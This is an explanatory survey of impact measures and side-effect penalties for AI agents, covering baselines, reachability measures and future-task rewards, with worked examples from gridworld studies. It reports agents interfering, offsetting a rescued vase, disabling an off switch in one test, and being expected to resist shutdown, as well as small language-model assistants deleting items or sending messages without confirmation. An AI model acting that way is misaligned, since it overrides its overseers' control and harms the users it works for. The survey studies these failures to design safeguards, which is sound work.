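# Causal models of side effects as general safety constraints for AI agents

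## What a side effect is, and why designers want a general limit on them

In AI safety research, a side effect is a change that an agent causes but that its task does not require. An agent is any program that picks actions to pursue a goal, whether it steers a robot or issues commands on a computer. Since the 1990s, researchers have looked for ways to limit harmful side effects. Many want one general rule about what an agent's actions cause, instead of a separate list of prohibitions for every task. Such a rule needs some account of cause and effect, because it has to distinguish changes the agent caused from those that would have happened anyway.

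*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) compares two common examples. In one, a robot has to get from A to B as quickly as possible, and a vase stands on the shortest path. In the other, a robot has to make an omelette. Both robots will break something they cannot mend, but the first could walk around the vase and arrive slightly later, while the second cannot make an omelette without breaking eggs. A good rule would therefore stop the first robot from breaking the vase but allow the second to break the eggs.

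"Required" is a matter of degree. If the detour took an hour, or the vase filled the only doorway, the case would look more like the omelette. The definition also doesn't specify whether the change is bad. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) suggests that it usually will be, because people have already arranged their surroundings roughly as they like them, so a change nobody asked for is more likely to spoil something than to improve it.

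### Why a list of prohibitions falls short

The designer can penalize the robot for breaking the vase, but this approach works only for hazards the designer has foreseen. Amodei and colleagues point out that the robot could cause many other kinds of damage in the room, such as shorting out an electrical socket or damaging the walls.

Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, proposed an early way to list the side effects an agent must avoid. They imagined a software agent that is told to bring disk use below 90% and does so by deleting irreplaceable documents. To prevent this, a designer can attach a "dont-disturb" constraint to a stated condition, such as that no file may be deleted without a copy on tape. The planner checks each action against every constraint, and if deleting a file would break one, it must first archive the file or find another way to free space. This protects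 only what the designer thought to list. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, judged that specifying every such constraint is laborious, brittle and unlikely to carry over to new settings.

Researchers in logic-based AI described a similar difficulty in 1969 and named it the frame problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Frame Problem* illustrates it with two rules: painting an object changes its colour, and moving an object changes its position. Suppose a program paints a red object blue and then moves it to the garden. The program cannot conclude that the object is still blue, because the two rules don't exclude the possibility that moving it changed its colour. The designer has to add that moving an object doesn't change its colour and that painting it doesn't change its position. For M actions and N properties, the designer needs almost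 M × N of these extra statements. Logicians eventually found workable ways to state instead, as a default, that a property stays the same unless there is evidence to the contrary.

A reward function has the same gap, but it leaves out designers' wishes rather than facts. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) write in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* that designers must specify what to do and also "the much larger space of what not to do". A general limit on side effects provides the corresponding default, which is that the agent should leave things as they would have been unless the task requires changing them.

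One part of the frame problem remained after the technical fix, and it also applies to side effects. The philosopher Jerry Fodor defined a "fridgeon" as any particle at a moment when his fridge is switched on. Turning the fridge off then changes a property of every particle in the universe, so "most things stay the same" holds only under a sensible choice of which properties to count. Amodei and colleagues raise the same problem with a spinning fan, which is either a constant environment or a constantly changing one, depending on how the designer describes its state. A general rule therefore does not spare the designer all the listing, because someone still has to choose the properties whose change matters.

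Language models that use tools can also cause side effects. In *Small agents should know what their tools do*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) ran small language models as office assistants in a simulated workspace. Before any extra training, their base model deleted items or sent messages without the user's confirmation 94 times on one set of test tasks. They label every tool by its effect as pure calculation, reading, writing, or destructive, where destructive means that the effect can't be undone. A single instruction to ask before any destructive call then covers both cancelling a meeting and refunding a shop order. Models that never saw the labels in training tied the habit of asking to particular tool names, as if the rule were a list of tools, and lost much of the habit on unfamiliar ones.

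A rule is task-agnostic if the designer defines it once for an environment and applies it unchanged to every task. Designers want such a rule because side effects resemble each other more than tasks do. Painting and cleaning are different tasks, for example, but a robot doing either should avoid knocking over furniture. Shah and colleagues raise the main objection, that a penalty on change also penalizes changes people want. In one of their simulations, a toy train stops unless the robot gives it a fresh battery, but the stated reward is only for reaching a door. Agents with a penalty on change treated using the battery as damage and let the train run down.

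That criticism seems fair, but limited in scope. A limit on side effects can keep an agent from causing damage, but it can't supply wishes that the designer forgot to state. In an interview on the podcast AXRP, Krakovna described the aim as "minimalistic value alignment" and doubted that a side-effect measure could be useful without drawing on human preferences at all.

### The agent's choice as a mathematical problem

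To turn any of this into a rule for a machine, researchers need a precise description of the agent's choice. Most use a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function P(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of reaching state s′ after action a in state s, a reward function R(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks rewards the later they come.

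Take the room with the vase, and borrow the rewards that Leike and colleagues use in their test worlds: −1 for every move and +50 for reaching the goal. The straight path takes two moves and breaks the vase. The detour takes four. A state records where the robot stands and whether the vase is whole. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state, such as "always go around". The return of a run is the sum of its discounted rewards:

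G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With no discounting (γ = 1), the straight path returns 50 − 2 = 48 and the detour returns 50 − 4 = 46. With γ = 0.9, they return 43.1 and 33.0. The gap is larger because the detour delays the large reward at the end.

Because chance can intervene, agents compare expected returns. The value V(s) is the expected return from state s under a given policy. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy after that. For the best possible policy, marked with a star, the two are linked by the Bellman equation:

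Q\*(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V\*(s′)

The sum runs over all possible next states, and V\*(s) is the largest Q\*(s, a) among the available actions. In the undiscounted room, Q\* at the start is 48 for stepping straight ahead and 46 for the detour. The optimal policy therefore breaks the vase, and a better learner would only find the shortcut sooner. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) define side effects with this in mind, concentrating on those that would remain even if an oracle supplied the optimal policy for the stated reward. They leave accidents during learning to a separate field called safe exploration.

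### What a causal model adds

A structural causal model has variables of interest, background variables that represent outside influences (the "noise"), and one equation for each variable of interest. The equation determines the variable's value from its direct causes and its noise. Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Reinforcement Learning*, use scurvy as an example. Eating fruit determines a sailor's intake of vitamin C, which, together with other circumstances, determines whether he falls ill. Fruit does not appear in the equation for illness because it affects illness only through vitamin C.

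An intervention, written do(X = x), replaces the equation for X with the constant x and leaves every other equation as it was. This lets one separate three questions that ordinary speech tends to blur:

- **After an observation:** how common is scurvy among sailors who happen to eat fruit? The answer, P(scurvy | fruit), may flatter the fruit, because those sailors may be officers who live better in other ways.
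- **After an intervention:** how common would scurvy be if the captain made the whole crew eat fruit? This is P(scurvy | do(fruit)).
- **In a counterfactual:** this sailor ate meat and fell ill. Would he have stayed healthy on fruit?

The counterfactual holds fixed everything particular to this sailor. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) defines it as the outcome under an intervention with the same noise as in the actual case. Deng and colleagues stress that being able to answer one of these questions almost never means being able to answer the ones below it in the list.

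An MDP can be written in this scheme as a single equation, s′ = f(s, a, u), where the noise u accounts for all the chance in the transition. Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026) explain in *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* that the transition function P(s′ | s, a) is then an interventional probability, the chance of s′ if one sets the state to s and the action to a. This is enough for planning but not for a counterfactual, as a variation on the vase example shows.

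Suppose the vase is on a shelf beside a railway line. If the robot passes close to the shelf, the vase falls with probability 0.5. If the robot keeps away, passing trains bring the vase down with probability 0.4. Suppose the robot passes close and the vase falls. To work out whether it would have fallen anyway, one infers from the fall what the noise could have been, changes the action to "keep away", and recomputes the outcome with that noise.

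The two probabilities do not determine the probability that the vase would have fallen anyway. Any train that can topple the vase may do so wherever the robot is, with the robot only adding a few more falls. In that case, the vase would have fallen anyway with probability 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. Alternatively, the robot's bulk may steady the shelf against those trains, while its bumper knocks the vase off on days without them. The probability is then 0. Both cases fit the transition function exactly, but the robot is mostly blameless in the first and entirely to blame in the second.

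Lally and colleagues respond by computing upper and lower bounds over all the causal models that fit, then tightening them with extra assumptions. One assumption is that seeing an outcome cannot make it less likely in the counterfactual. In the shelf example, this assumption rules out the steadying story and leaves a range from 0.4 to 0.8, which is still wide.

How much this distinction matters depends on the rule. A designer needs only two interventional predictions to compare the expected results of acting and waiting, but needs the counterfactual to determine whether the agent made a particular person worse off, as formal definitions of harm do. In a world without chance, the interventional prediction and the counterfactual are the same because there is no noise to infer. The boxes and conveyor belts in Krakovna and colleagues' test worlds move deterministically, so the "counterfactual"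 states in that work require only a transition function.

### Penalty or hard limit

Suppose now that the designer has some number d for how much the agent has changed the world. One option is to subtract it from the reward. Krakovna and colleagues give the agent, at each step,

r(s, a) − β · d(s′; b)

where r is the task reward, b is the state used for comparison, and β is a weight. Let a broken vase count as 1, charged once, at the moment it breaks. In the undiscounted room the straight path now returns 48 − β against 46 for the detour, so any β above 2 saves the vase. Let the omelette be worth 48 as well, with refusal worth 0, and let each of three eggs count as 1. The robot cooks as long as 48 − 3β is positive, that is, for β below 16. Any weight between 2 and 16 gives the right behaviour in both cases.

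The other option is a hard constraint, under which the agent maximises the return but never lets its impact exceed a limit. Krakovna and colleagues consider a natural one, that the agent must never make its starting state unreachable. Whole eggs are part of the starting state, so this rule forbids the omelette however large the reward for it. Raising the limit does not fully solve the problem. Amodei and colleagues mention giving an agent a "budget" of impact, but a budget large enough to break three eggs also lets the robot in the other room smash the vase to save two moves.

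Penalties have the opposite weakness, because a large enough reward can outweigh the penalty for any amount of damage. If the vase stood on a path that saved twenty moves, a weight of 10 would no longer protect it. The right weight also depends on details unrelated to the vase. At γ = 0.9, for example, the original room needs a β above 10.1 instead of 2. This makes it hard to use a penalty as a rule that designers set once and leave alone.

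A trial in *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) shows the trade-off between preventing harm and being helpful. Language-model agents could do favours for one another, but some favours were traps that would hurt an absent team. A penalty on such harm cut the harm rate among the trap favours from 43.9% to 24.1%. It also cut the share of all favours granted from 77.5% to 70.5%, so part of the reduction in harm came from agents helping less.

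Some designs mix the two. In Weld and Etzioni's design, "dont-disturb" constraints override the user's goal, but the goal overrides the weaker "restore" constraint, which requires the agent to tidy up after itself. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) keeps a penalty but adjusts its weight during operation to guarantee a bound on how often violations occur. This gives some of the assurance of a hard limit, although it still permits a rare disaster.

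### The working parts of a rule

Lindner and colleagues write the general form of these penalties as

R(s) = R_spec(s) − λ · d(s, b)

where R_spec is the reward that the designer specified. Most proposals differ only in how they fill in the remaining symbols. The baseline b is the state or course of events with which the agent's results are compared, such as the starting state, or what would have followed had the agent taken the no-op, the action of doing nothing for one step. The deviation measure d is the formula that scores the difference between the actual state and the baseline. Together they make up an impact measure. The weight λ (β in Krakovna and colleagues' notation) sets the exchange rate between impact and task reward, and a designer who prefers a hard constraint puts a limit on d in its place.

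The formula has no symbol for the last part, the model that predicts effects, but the agent needs this model to work out b, which describes events that never took place, and to predict d before it acts. In a grid world, the designer can write out the full transition function. A robot in a real kitchen, or a program with access to someone's mailbox, has to learn its model from data, and the penalty does not cover any effect the model leaves out.

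## Choosing what would have happened otherwise

Whether a robot has changed a room depends on the baseline, which is the state the room is compared with. The baseline could be the room as the robot found it, as it would be if nobody had ever switched the robot on, or as it would be if the robot had stood still for the last second. The choice determines which changes are attributed to the robot. In simulations, agents given a badly chosen baseline have learned to take food away from a diner and to put a vase back in danger just after rescuing it.

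### The world in which the AI stayed off

Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, compared the world in which an AI is running with the world in which it never came on. They had in mind a very powerful AI that might seize the Earth's resources because someone told it to make paperclips. Their agent maximises

U = u − μR

where u scores the task, R is the penalty for impact and μ is the weight. They cap u at a level that the AI can nearly reach without much difficulty, so that a spectacular success cannot pay for a spectacular impact.

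The comparison only makes sense if the AI has some chance of staying off. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore send the start signal through an unstable gas that very occasionally blocks it. Let X be the event that the signal gets through and ¬X the event that it doesn't. The AI has a low impact if the world given X is much like the world given ¬X.

"Given" here means ordinary conditional probability. In a footnote, Armstrong and Levinstein grant that a counterfactual supposition may be better for finding what X causes rather than what X is evidence for, but set the matter aside for simplicity. These can differ, as they did for the sailors who happened to eat fruit. The gas removes most of this problem because chance decides whether the AI runs, so conditioning on X gives the same answer as intervening to set X.

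A blocked signal would still have effects, because people would notice the failure and try the switch again. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest making the AI disregard such attempts and sealing it in a box so that nobody outside can tell whether it is on. Its decisions would then be the only source of visible impact.

The next difficulty is that any two histories soon differ in the position of countless atoms. The proposed remedy is coarse-graining, which means describing the world by millions or billions of chosen variables and treating two worlds as the same if all the values match. The examples include the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the night at the South Pole and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. If V_w is the list of values in world w, the penalty is

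R = max over w of |P(V_w | X) − P(V_w | ¬X)|

The AI uses its own estimate of R, so nobody has to measure the variables. But the designer must leave out variables tied directly to X, such as the AI's own electricity use. The hope is that an AI cannot gain much power without disturbing some of the remaining variables.

Using probabilities also handles chaotic effects. Suppose the AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter, who votes differently because he had apricots instead of biscuits, and his vote decides the election. The effect is huge, but nobody could have predicted it, so the choice of breakfast hardly changes the probabilities and R stays small.

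However, this formula can miss large effects, because with so many variables there are more possible lists than particles in the reachable universe, and each may have a tiny probability. Suppose a thousand lists are equally likely without the AI, and a different thousand are equally likely with it. R is then only 0.001, although the two sets have no list in common. The maximum detects an AI that forces the world into one particular state, but can miss one that could leave it in any of many unfamiliar states. Adding up the differences over all lists would detect both. Also, because this R cannot exceed 1, the cap on u protects anyone only if μ is large compared with the whole range of u.

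Armstrong and Levinstein sketch several other measures:

- **Importance:** take a large set of utility functions (rules that score whole worlds) and check how far learning X would shift the expected score of any of them, whatever other facts one already knows.
- **Detectability:** suppose an observer fifty years later receives the evidence about the world bit by bit. The less of it the observer needs before the odds for or against X reach ten to one, the greater the impact.
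- **Shape:** compare the means, variances and peaks of the two probability distributions without asking what they describe. An AI might pass this test with a future that it had thoroughly optimised for its own goal.

All of these penalise useful effects along with harmful ones. Lowering the penalty weight μ until the AI does something is risky, because a single step might take it from inactivity to dangerous behaviour. Armstrong and Levinstein prefer to adjust the comparison. In their example, a laser needs two coordinates to hit an approaching asteroid, and two AIs supply one each. Each AI counts its impact only in worlds where the other is off. The laser misses in those worlds anyway, so giving the right coordinate changes little. Both AIs therefore give the right coordinates, and the asteroid is deflected. This method fails if the AIs can observe each other.

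Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, use the same kind of baseline to separate beneficial from detrimental performance. They add to the MDP a separate set of transition probabilities for what happens if nobody deploys the agent. Performance is detrimental if its expected return, under the designer's true preferences, is lower than the expected return without the agent. A robot that knocks over a vase falls below this baseline, but not far enough to count as a catastrophe. Most work on side effects has instead represented the agent's absence with a no-op, which is an action the agent could choose.

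### Interference and offsetting

The simplest baseline is the starting state, s₀, which makes the agent responsible for every change since then.

Krakovna and colleagues illustrated the problem with a small simulated restaurant. A conveyor belt moves a dish of sushi one square after each of the agent's actions, and a hungry person eats it at the end of the belt. The agent gets a reward of 50 for reaching a goal square, and it can get there in the same number of steps whether or not it knocks the sushi off the belt. Eating is irreversible, so once the person eats the sushi, the world can't return to s₀. An agent penalized for such changes can lower its penalty by removing the sushi, a behavior called interference.

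The inaction baseline avoids this by comparing the actual state with the state that would have resulted if the agent had taken the no-op at every step from the start. The person eats the sushi in that world too, so the baseline gives the agent no reason to prevent it.

The same paper shows the drawback with a vase on a conveyor belt. The vase will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns 50 for taking it off. The vase breaks in the inaction baseline, so a rescued vase counts as a deviation for as long as it stays whole. Suppose the baseline vase breaks at step 5 of a 20-step run, and each later step with an intact vase counts as a deviation of 1. An agent that rescues the vase and then does nothing more gets 50 − 15β. If it immediately puts the vase back on the belt, so that it breaks two steps late, it gets 50 − 2β. The agent keeps the reward either way, so any positive β favours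 putting the vase back, which is known as offsetting.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to remove this incentive. This baseline is the state that would have resulted if the agent had replaced only its last action with the no-op. The agent is penalized only once for rescuing the vase, when it collects the reward, because the baseline includes the rescued vase from the next step on.

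Krakovna and colleagues tested every baseline with three deviation measures: unreachability (how hard it is to get back to the baseline state), relative reachability (how much harder it has become to reach other states) and attainable utility (how much the agent's ability to achieve other goals has changed).

| Undesired behaviour | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
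| Taking the sushi off the belt | Yes, except with unreachability | No | No |
| Putting the vase back on the belt | No | Yes, with most versions of the measures | No |

The exceptions were largely accidental. With the unreachability penalty, the agent left the sushi alone because it could not return to the starting state whatever it did, so the penalty was always at its maximum and did not affect its choices. On the vase belt, some versions of the measures penalize only permanent losses. Taking a vase off the belt is reversible, so these versions did not penalize it and the agent had no penalty to offset.

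The stepwise baseline also raises an easier causal question. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) points out that choosing between next actions does not require a counterfactual, unlike using a baseline in which the agent never acted.

Researchers still use the stepwise idea. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) adopts it because this approach penalizes each effect only once and does not penalize inaction. *Counterfactual Quotient Models* (2026) describes a related comparison that scores each future event by how much more or less likely an action makes it than a reference would. Only the first action differs between the two futures, and the agent then follows the same policy in both.

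### Effects that arrive later

An agent that drops a vase from a tall building illustrates the main gap in the stepwise baseline. One step later, the vase is still falling and intact. When it hits the ground, doing nothing at that last step would not have saved it, so the baseline also includes the broken vase and the agent is never penalized.

The usual repair is an inaction rollout. From the actual state and from the baseline state, one simulates what follows if the agent does nothing from then on, and compares the two futures. For unreachability, Krakovna and colleagues use the weighted average

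(1 − γ) Σ γᵏ d(sₖ; bₖ)

where sₖ and bₖ are the two states after k no-ops. If a broken vase counts as 1 and the vase breaks after two steps, the average is γ², or 0.81 at γ = 0.9. For a vase that takes twenty steps to fall, it is only 0.12. The agent therefore pays at the moment it lets go, but it pays little for damage that is slow to arrive.

Rollouts do not solve the whole problem. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) shows this with an agent that has to open its front door to go to a shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. With the stepwise baseline and rollouts, the agent is penalized for the vase when it opens the door, because the rollout from that state has it doing nothing while the wind blows. Once the agent is outside, the baseline includes the broken vase, since the vase will break if the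 agent does nothing. Walking away adds no further penalty and closing the door does not cancel the earlier one, so the agent has no reason to prevent the damage. The plain inaction baseline does give it a reason to close the door, because in that baseline the agent never left the house and the vase is whole.

*Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Krakovna, posting as Vika, 2020) gives a more dangerous version. An agent driving a car accelerates towards its destination, and the car then keeps its speed by default. A pedestrian is crossing at a red light ahead. The agent receives the penalty for the predicted collision when it accelerates. After that, running the light adds no penalty, and braking may even add one.

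Closing the door and braking are both offsetting, so a baseline that removes every incentive to offset removes good ones too. Vika distinguishes effects that are part of the task from those that are not. The task with the belt was to save the vase, so the agent should not undo that, but opening the door was only a means of getting to the shop. For this reason the 2020 paper went back to running the baseline from the start, although the 2019 version of the earlier paper by Krakovna and colleagues had favoured the stepwise baseline.

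That brings back the problem of the vase on the belt. One remedy is to reward the agent for every step in which the vase is safe, so that the agent loses more by putting it back than it gains. Lindner and colleagues raise three objections to this. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent ignore side effects of the finished state. Some tasks have no finished state. And an agent that keeps receiving reward after the job is done has a reason to avoid being switched off.

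Vika also suggests restarting the inaction baseline whenever the agent receives a task reward. The baseline would then restart with the vase already safe in the belt world, and would still start inside the house in the door example. The agent would behave well in both. This works only if rewards are rare and mark real achievements. An agent that earned a point for each step towards the shop would restart its baseline on the doorstep, with the door open.

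Lindner and colleagues would instead use a causal graph of how the agent's actions affect the environment. The consequences of the task are then the variables that depend causally on the goal state. The agent must leave those alone and may offset anything else. This is the most direct answer to the problem, but few designers have such a graph, and Lindner and colleagues leave open how to extend the approach to tasks without a goal state. Naiff and Goel propose a rougher compromise, running the baseline over a limited window. The agent can then undo recent changes but has no reason to reverse old ones, which other people may have built on.

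### Defining an incentive to interfere

The sushi world shows interference by example. The 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues turns it into a definition. Let π′ be the baseline policy, such as always taking the no-op, and let r_aux be whatever extra reward or penalty the designer has added to limit side effects. Set the task reward to zero, so that the agent has no legitimate reason to do anything, and compute the value of each policy π from the extra term alone:

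W_π(s₀) = E[Σ γᵗ r_aux(sₜ)]

There is an interference incentive if some policy has a higher W than π′.

"Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks" adds a future-task reward, which the agent receives for being able to complete a randomly drawn later task. The reward is smaller for tasks that would take longer. On its own, it creates an interference incentive, as an example with two states shows. In the first state, the sushi is on the belt. By default, someone eats it, and the world moves permanently to the second state. Suppose the later task is equally likely to be reaching the first state or the second, γ = 0.9, and the future-task reward has a weight of 1. Leaving out the first step, which is the same for both policies, the default course is worth 0.45. Keeping the sushi on the belt is worth 0.855, because both states remain within reach.

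The fix is to imagine a second agent that has followed the baseline policy up to now. Both agents then attempt the later task, and the real one receives its reward only once both have finished. If they need n and n′ steps, the reward is γ^max(n, n′). Once the baseline policy has led to the second state, the imaginary agent cannot get the sushi back, so the real one gains nothing from having kept it. Following the baseline is still worth 0.45, but interfering is now worth only 0.405, because an agent that interferes reaches the second state a step late.

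The general proof uses the same idea. Since max(n, n′) is never smaller than n′, the reward for each task at every time step is at most γ^n′. An agent that follows the baseline policy is always in the same state as the imaginary agent, so it always gets exactly γ^n′. No policy can do better, so there is no interference incentive.

In the sushi world, agents with the plain future-task reward interfered in every run, while agents with the corrected version never did. When a neural network estimated the rewards, the correction reduced the average number of interferences per run from 0.64 to 0.05.

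The proof covers only deterministic worlds. Krakovna and colleagues describe a person who walks into a room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. If a later task needs the vase and the designer samples the baseline world independently of the real one, an agent that stays out of the way has a whole vase in both worlds with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, ignoring discounting. An agent that blocks the person's path raises this to 0.9, so it has an incentive to interfere. The incentive disappears if the same random outcome is used in both worlds, because the vase is then whole in both with probability 0.9 whatever the agent does. But using the same outcome requires a counterfactual, and Krakovna and colleagues do not see how to obtain one outside a simulator.

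Lindner and colleagues see promise in the opposite approach of returning to Armstrong and Levinstein's probabilities, which average over every disturbance that the agent did not cause. In a chaotic world, any action leads to a history quite unlike the baseline, so a penalty based on one specific history pushes the agent towards doing nothing. Averaging has a drawback too, because an agent that kept the clumsy visitor out but broke the vase itself 10% of the time would leave the probabilities unchanged and incur no penalty.

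### When doing nothing is dangerous

Every inaction baseline depends on doing nothing being a reasonable default, but a driver who does nothing on a winding road will crash. Krakovna and colleagues note that a car-driving agent with the stepwise baseline would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, since the coffee would also have spilled in the crash. The baseline that runs from the start has the same fault if the agent takes over a car that is already moving. Rollouts also have this problem. In an example from Lindner and colleagues, using a rollout to evaluate a jump means treating the agent as if it could do nothing about landing. They recommend simulating the agent's own policy after the action instead.

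Researchers disagree about what the baseline should represent. Lindner and colleagues want it to represent a safe policy. Krakovna and colleagues (2020) argue that it should represent what happens by default, however bad, because its purpose is to filter out events that the agent did not cause. That view suits a cleaning robot, whose absence leaves the room as it was. It is much less convincing for an agent that is already driving a car, because letting go of the wheel is also an action. The same question arises for formal definitions of harm that require a default action.

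One proposal is for experts to write a safe default for each setting, such as following the road, but this takes time and has to be repeated for every new kind of task. In the discussion under Vika's post, Alex Turner suggests training a "dumber" policy that behaves normally and using that as the default. He also considers comparing each outcome with the current state, but expects this to make agents resist being switched off, since a shutdown would count as a very large change.

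For software agents, *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) replaces the no-op with a weaker version of the same action. The default for sending an email is to save a draft, and the default for paying an invoice is to prepare the payment for someone to approve. The agent's toll is the predicted risk of acting minus the predicted risk of the default, assuming the same policy afterwards in both cases. A contract fixes the defaults in advance so an operator can't pick whichever one makes the toll smallest.

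Using a default for each type of action suits office software, where many actions have a harmless draft form, but steering has no such form. Someone also has to write the defaults, which brings back some of the listing that a general rule was supposed to avoid, although the same list can then serve every task.

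## Penalising lost reachability

After choosing a baseline, the designer needs a formula for how far the actual state has departed from it. The simplest formula counts the features that differ, but this count does not distinguish moving a box across the floor from wedging it in a corner, as Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) note in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*. Wedging the box is worse because the agent can't get it out again. Reachability measures therefore compare what the agent can still bring about from the actual state with what it could bring about from the baseline.

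### From unreachability to relative reachability

In their 2018 paper, Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of state y from state x as

R(x; y) = max over π of E[γ_r^N]

where N is the number of steps that policy π takes to get from x to y, and γ_r is a discount factor. At γ_r = 0.9, a state three steps away has a reachability of 0.9³ = 0.73, and a state that the agent can never reach has a reachability of 0. The agent can compute R one step at a time:

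R(y; y) = 1

R(x; y) = γ_r · max over a of Σ P(z | x, a) R(z; y), for x ≠ y

The sum runs over the possible next states z. This is the Bellman equation for an agent whose only reward is 1 for arriving at y. Suppose a robot must push open a stiff door and each push works half the time. With γ_r = 0.9, R = 0.9 × (0.5 + 0.5R), which gives R ≈ 0.82. With γ_r = 1, delay does not reduce R, so R is the best achievable probability of ever reaching y. For the door, that probability is 1.

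The unreachability penalty is

d_UR(s; b) = 1 − R(s; b)

where s is the actual state and b is the baseline. With γ_r = 1, it penalizes only changes that the agent might be unable to undo. With a smaller γ_r, it also charges for reversible changes, according to how long they take to reverse.

After any irreversible change, R(s; b) is 0 and the penalty is at its maximum of 1. With the starting-state or inaction baseline, an agent that has broken one vase can then break ninety-nine more without increasing the penalty. The stepwise baseline penalises each new action, but the penalty is the same for knocking over one vase as for knocking over a whole shelf of them. This is a serious fault when the task itself requires something irreversible. With either of the first two baselines, a robot making an omelette reaches the maximum penalty when it breaks the first egg, and setting the kitchen on fire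 after that would add no further penalty.

Relative reachability asks about every state instead of only the baseline:

d_RR(s; b) = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(b; g) − R(s; g), 0)

The sum runs over all |S| states g in the world. Each term is how much harder g is to reach than it would have been from the baseline, and the maximum with 0 ignores states that have become easier to reach.

Krakovna and colleagues give an example with two vases, which the agent can break but not mend. The four possible states are "both whole", "only the left broken", "only the right broken" and "both broken". The baseline is "both whole", from which the agent can reach all four. Once it breaks the left vase, it can no longer reach "both whole" or "only the right broken". With γ_r = 1, the penalty is 2/4 = 0.5. With γ_r = 0.9, losing "only the right broken" counts for 0.9 because that state was one step from the baseline,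 so the penalty is (1 + 0.9)/4 = 0.475.

| Actual state | Unreachability | Relative reachability, γ_r = 1 | Relative reachability, γ_r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both whole | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Left vase broken | 1 | 0.5 | 0.475 |
| Both broken | 1 | 0.75 | 0.7 |

Relative reachability penalises breaking two vases more than breaking one, but each further vase adds only half as much to the penalty as the one before. With n vases there are 2ⁿ states, and each breakage halves the number that the agent can still reach. The penalty for breaking k vases is therefore 1 − 1/2ᵏ at γ_r = 1. The first vase adds 0.5, the tenth about 0.001, and the hundredth practically nothing.

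The score also depends on how finely the designer divides the world into states. Suppose the model also records whether the left vase, when whole, holds flowers, and the agent can put them in or take them out. The model now has six states, and breaking the left vase makes four of them unreachable. The penalty rises from 0.5 to 0.67, although the agent has broken the same vase. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) rejects single states as goals partly because such goals behave badly when the world model is refined. Averaging over features such as "the left vase is whole" would penalise breaking any vase equally, but someone would have to choose the features.

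Ignoring gains can also allow unsafe behaviour. In one of the 2018 tests, the agent could disable an off switch that would otherwise end the run before it reached its goal. Relative reachability with the inaction baseline did not prevent this, but a version that penalised gains as well as losses did. That version also discourages useful changes, because these often make more states reachable.

### The box experiment

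Krakovna and colleagues compared the two penalties in a small grid world where a box blocks the agent's way to its goal. The agent can push boxes but not pull them. On the shortest path, the agent pushes the box down into a corner and can never move it out. On a slightly longer path, the agent pushes the box to the right. It can push the box back, but then ends up on the wrong side of the box. The agent therefore can't restore the exact starting state after taking either path.

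The agent received a reward of 50 for reaching the goal and −1 for each move. The experimenters trained it by trial and error over 10,000 runs for each of 20 random seeds. They scaled the results so that pushing the box into the corner scored 0 and taking the longer path scored 1. The unreachability penalty scored 0 with all three baselines, the same as no penalty, because it was at its maximum whichever way the agent pushed the box. Relative reachability scored close to 1 with all three, because pushing the box into the corner cuts off every state in which the box is somewhere else, while pushing it to the right cuts off far fewer.

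The experiment isolates the fault in unreachability well, but it makes relative reachability look better as a general rule than it is. For each penalty in each world, the experimenters tried eight weights from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one that produced the best behaviour on a score hidden from the agent. A designer who could compute that score would not need a side-effect penalty. The agent also had a perfect model of what would happen if it did nothing.

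### Rewards for tasks that may come later

The future-task method yields nearly the same measure from a different premise. Krakovna and colleagues (2020) argue that side effects matter because people may later want the agent to do something else in the same place. An agent that has broken the vase, for example, can't later put flowers in it. The designer therefore only has to define possible later tasks, which is easier than defining side effects.

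At each step, the agent assumes that the current task ends now with probability 1 − γ. It then draws a later task of the form "reach state g", with every state equally likely. The reward for that task is γ^max(n, n′), as before, where n and n′ are the numbers of steps the agent and the imaginary baseline agent need to reach g. If either can't get there, the reward is 0, so a goal counts only if the baseline could have reached it too. The agent averages this reward over many draws, multiplies it by a weight, and adds it to the task reward. If the only later task is "return to the starting state" and there is no baseline, the method reduces to an ordinary reward for reversibility.

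In a deterministic world, γⁿ is the reachability of g from the actual state s, and γ^n′ is its reachability from the baseline b. The larger exponent gives the smaller number, so the reward for goal g is

min(R(s; g), R(b; g)) = R(b; g) − max(R(b; g) − R(s; g), 0)

Averaging over all goals turns the last term into relative reachability:

average reward = average of R(b; g) − d_RR(s; b)

In the room with two vases, at a discount of 0.9, the baseline's average reachability is (1 + 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.81)/4 = 0.9025. The penalty for breaking the left vase is 0.475, which leaves a reward of 0.4275. If the baseline policy runs from the start, the agent can't influence the baseline's average, so it maximises its reward by losing as little reachability as possible.

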